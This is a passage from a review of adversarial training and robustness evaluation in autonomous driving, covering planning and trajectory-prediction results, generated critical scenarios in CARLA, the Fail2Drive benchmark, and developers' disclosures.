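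| Model and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, standard | 1.08 m | 2.43 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, PGD on images | 1.46 m | 2.00 m | 2.31 m |
| UniAD, module-wise | 1.28 m | 1.72 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, standard | 0.73 m | 0.93 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD, PGD on images | 1.26 m | 1.31 m | 1.42 m |
| VAD, module-wise | 1.08 m | 0.89 m | 1.24 m |

For UniAD, module-wise training raised the clean error by 0.20 metres, about half as much as ordinary PGD training did, and gave better protection. VAD gained much less protection, and its clean error rose by 0.35 metres, or 48%.

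The VAD figures are hard to accept because the adversarially trained model did better under PGD than with no attack. Its error was 1.08 metres on clean inputs, but as low as 0.72 metres under attacks made against other models. An attack on the summed loss need not worsen the planned path, but it should not improve it by this much. The clean figure may be wrong, and the true loss of clean accuracy could be smaller.

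Zhang and colleagues then ran both systems in closed loop in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to every camera image. The driving score combines penalties for collisions and other infractions with the share of the route completed.

| Model | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Module-wise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The paper gives no result for the robustly trained models without an attack, so the experiment does not measure the clean loss in closed loop. If these models would drive at least as well without the noise, the table implies a loss of at most about 0.6 points for UniAD and 2.3 for VAD. But the paper's text gives VAD's last score as 26.87, which would raise its limit to about 11 points. The noise also had little effect on UniAD, lowering the standard model's score by only 1.5 points. Both systems drove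 badly even without an attack, and UniAD completed only 4% of merging tasks, so adversarial training had little room to make them worse.

### Predicting where other vehicles will go

Trajectory prediction is the module between perception and planning. It predicts the future paths of nearby road users from their past positions. An attacker can interfere with it by driving slightly oddly, without tampering with any sensor.

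Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker shift its past positions by up to half a metre or one metre. One metre is about as far as a car can deviate without entering another lane. At half a metre, their method reduced the AgentFormer network's average error under attack from 5.09 to 2.73 metres (46%), while clean error rose from 1.86 to 1.91 metres (about 3%). Ordinary adversarial training did worse on both measures, with an error of 3.81 metres under attack and a clean error of 2.52 metres.

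An experiment on a smaller version of the network shows what caused the difference. AgentFormer draws random samples to produce several possible futures, and this randomness hides the gradient that an attack needs. Cao and colleagues first replaced the random samples with the most likely one while computing the attack, then added three more changes one at a time.

| Training, smaller AgentFormer | Clean error | Error under attack |
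|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.05 m | 6.86 m |
| Adversarial, with the improved attack | 2.61 m | 3.88 m |
| With a penalty on changes in the internal encoding | 2.29 m | 3.76 m |
| With clean examples in training as well | 2.23 m | 3.71 m |
| With augmented trajectories as well | 2.14 m | 3.69 m |

The three additions cut the clean loss from 0.56 to 0.09 metres while robustness improved slightly, so most of the original loss was avoidable. The penalty, which resembles the one in TRADES, accounted for more than half of the reduction. The augmented trajectories came from a simple model of vehicle motion that generates only paths a car could drive. They helped too, but they might also have helped the standard network, in which case the remaining loss is larger than 0.09 metres.

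With a planner attached, the standard AgentFormer caused 10 collisions under attack and the robust one caused none. This is encouraging for the driving system as a whole, but AgentFormer's input is a short list of positions, which is much simpler than an image. An attacker can change only a few numbers instead of millions, and physics limits their possible values. The 3% figure therefore does not estimate how much a camera network would lose.

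### Fine-tuning on generated critical scenarios

Other researchers train driving policies on simulated encounters designed to cause crashes. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses a language model to describe dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian who runs out from behind a bus stop. It then looks up matching pieces of simulator code, assembles them into a scene in CARLA, and adjusts speeds and distances to make a collision more likely.

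Fine-tuning a driving policy on scenes from eight routes reduced its collision rate from 55.9% to 4.3% on scenes from two other routes. Fine-tuning on scenes from the best of four rival generators reduced it to 13.5%. These figures are averages over eight kinds of traffic situation, with a separate policy fine-tuned for each.

In *ScenePilot* (May 2026), Ruan, Wang and colleagues, like Seyam and colleagues, try to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid. At each moment, they use the vehicles' speeds, positions, and braking and steering limits to compute a score that estimates whether the car could still avoid a collision. The generator looks for scenes in which the score stays positive but the car crashes anyway. On a new set of held-out scenes, fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes reduced the collision rate from 85.4% to 13.4%, while fine-tuning on ScenePilot's reduced it to 7.2%.

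The advantage varied by situation. In lane changes, the collision rate was 12.5% with ScenePilot and 55% with ChatScene, but with an obstacle on a straight road, it was 20% with ScenePilot and 5% with ChatScene. Each situation had about 40 test scenes, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Both studies test control more than perception. The policy receives only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's forward speed, its turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. It receives no images, so the results provide no evidence about a detector's clean accuracy. The weaknesses of such a simple policy also don't reliably predict those of other systems. When Ruan and colleagues replayed one set of left-turn scenes, the four-number policy crashed in 79% of them, while TransFuser, which drives from camera and LiDAR data, crashed in 16%.

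Neither paper reports how the fine-tuned policies drive in ordinary traffic. This matters because both groups found that the car learned to stop after long fine-tuning. To avoid this, they chose the saved version with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route on average. The dangerous encounter usually begins after about 30%, so a car that often stopped just beyond that point could still qualify, with few collisions, and be useless on the road. The ScenePilot paper warns that heavy reliance on adversarial examples can harm normal performance. Rerunning the policies on ordinary routes and reporting completion rates and journey times would have been a simple check.

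### Familiar and unfamiliar routes

Even a test on ordinary driving can miss a loss if the test situations repeat those used in training. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that CARLA benchmarks typically do this. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car blocking a lane at an unusual angle.

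Across the seven learned driving models tested, the share of routes driven successfully fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed versions. The table gives results for the four strongest models and for a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
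| SimLingo | camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based driver's results show that the changed routes are not much harder in themselves. Familiar routes also gave a misleading ranking, with SimLingo 0.8 points ahead of TransFuser++ on them but 6.1 points behind on the changed ones. Comparing standard and adversarial training on familiar routes could be similarly misleading, in favor of either method. Fail2Drive does not compare the two, but its paired design would suit that comparison well. Researchers could test both versions of a model on the familiar and changed routes in each pair and see whether adversarial training widens the gap in scores between them.

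Some of the failures had little to do with perception. When lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which does not need to perceive anything, did even worse on these routes, and its combined score fell by 69.5%. These crashes would have happened even with a more accurate detector, and a slight loss of accuracy might not have caused any more of them.

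In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models all fell from near-perfect scores to zero. SimLingo steered along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although its LiDAR can measure the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. The picture misled the models even though it had not been optimised to do so.

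### What developers disclose

Companies describe their use of synthetic data only in general terms. At its AI Day in August 2021, Tesla said it trained the networks in its cars partly on simulated images, mainly for scenes that are hard to find or label. In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative model that produces camera and LiDAR data for simulated driving. These announcements show that developers use synthetic scenes, but not how much the scenes raise or lower clean accuracy. Measuring that effect would require comparing the same network trained with and without the scenes, with the amount of training held equal.

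Adversarial training in deployed cars is even harder to assess from public information. Most of the researchers on Cao and colleagues' trajectory study worked at NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for automated driving. But they tested published research models on nuScenes, so their results do not show how NVIDIA trains its own products. Openpilot is easier to examine because outsiders can retrain its distance model. Chen and colleagues did so, but drivers do not use their retrained version.

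Crash statistics cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, because a fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, planner and choice of roads as well as on its perception networks. To show that effect, a developer would have to run two versions of the same network, one with adversarial training and one without, on the same recorded drives and in the same closed-loop tests. It would then have to publish the results by object type, distance and weather, along with the attack and its budget.
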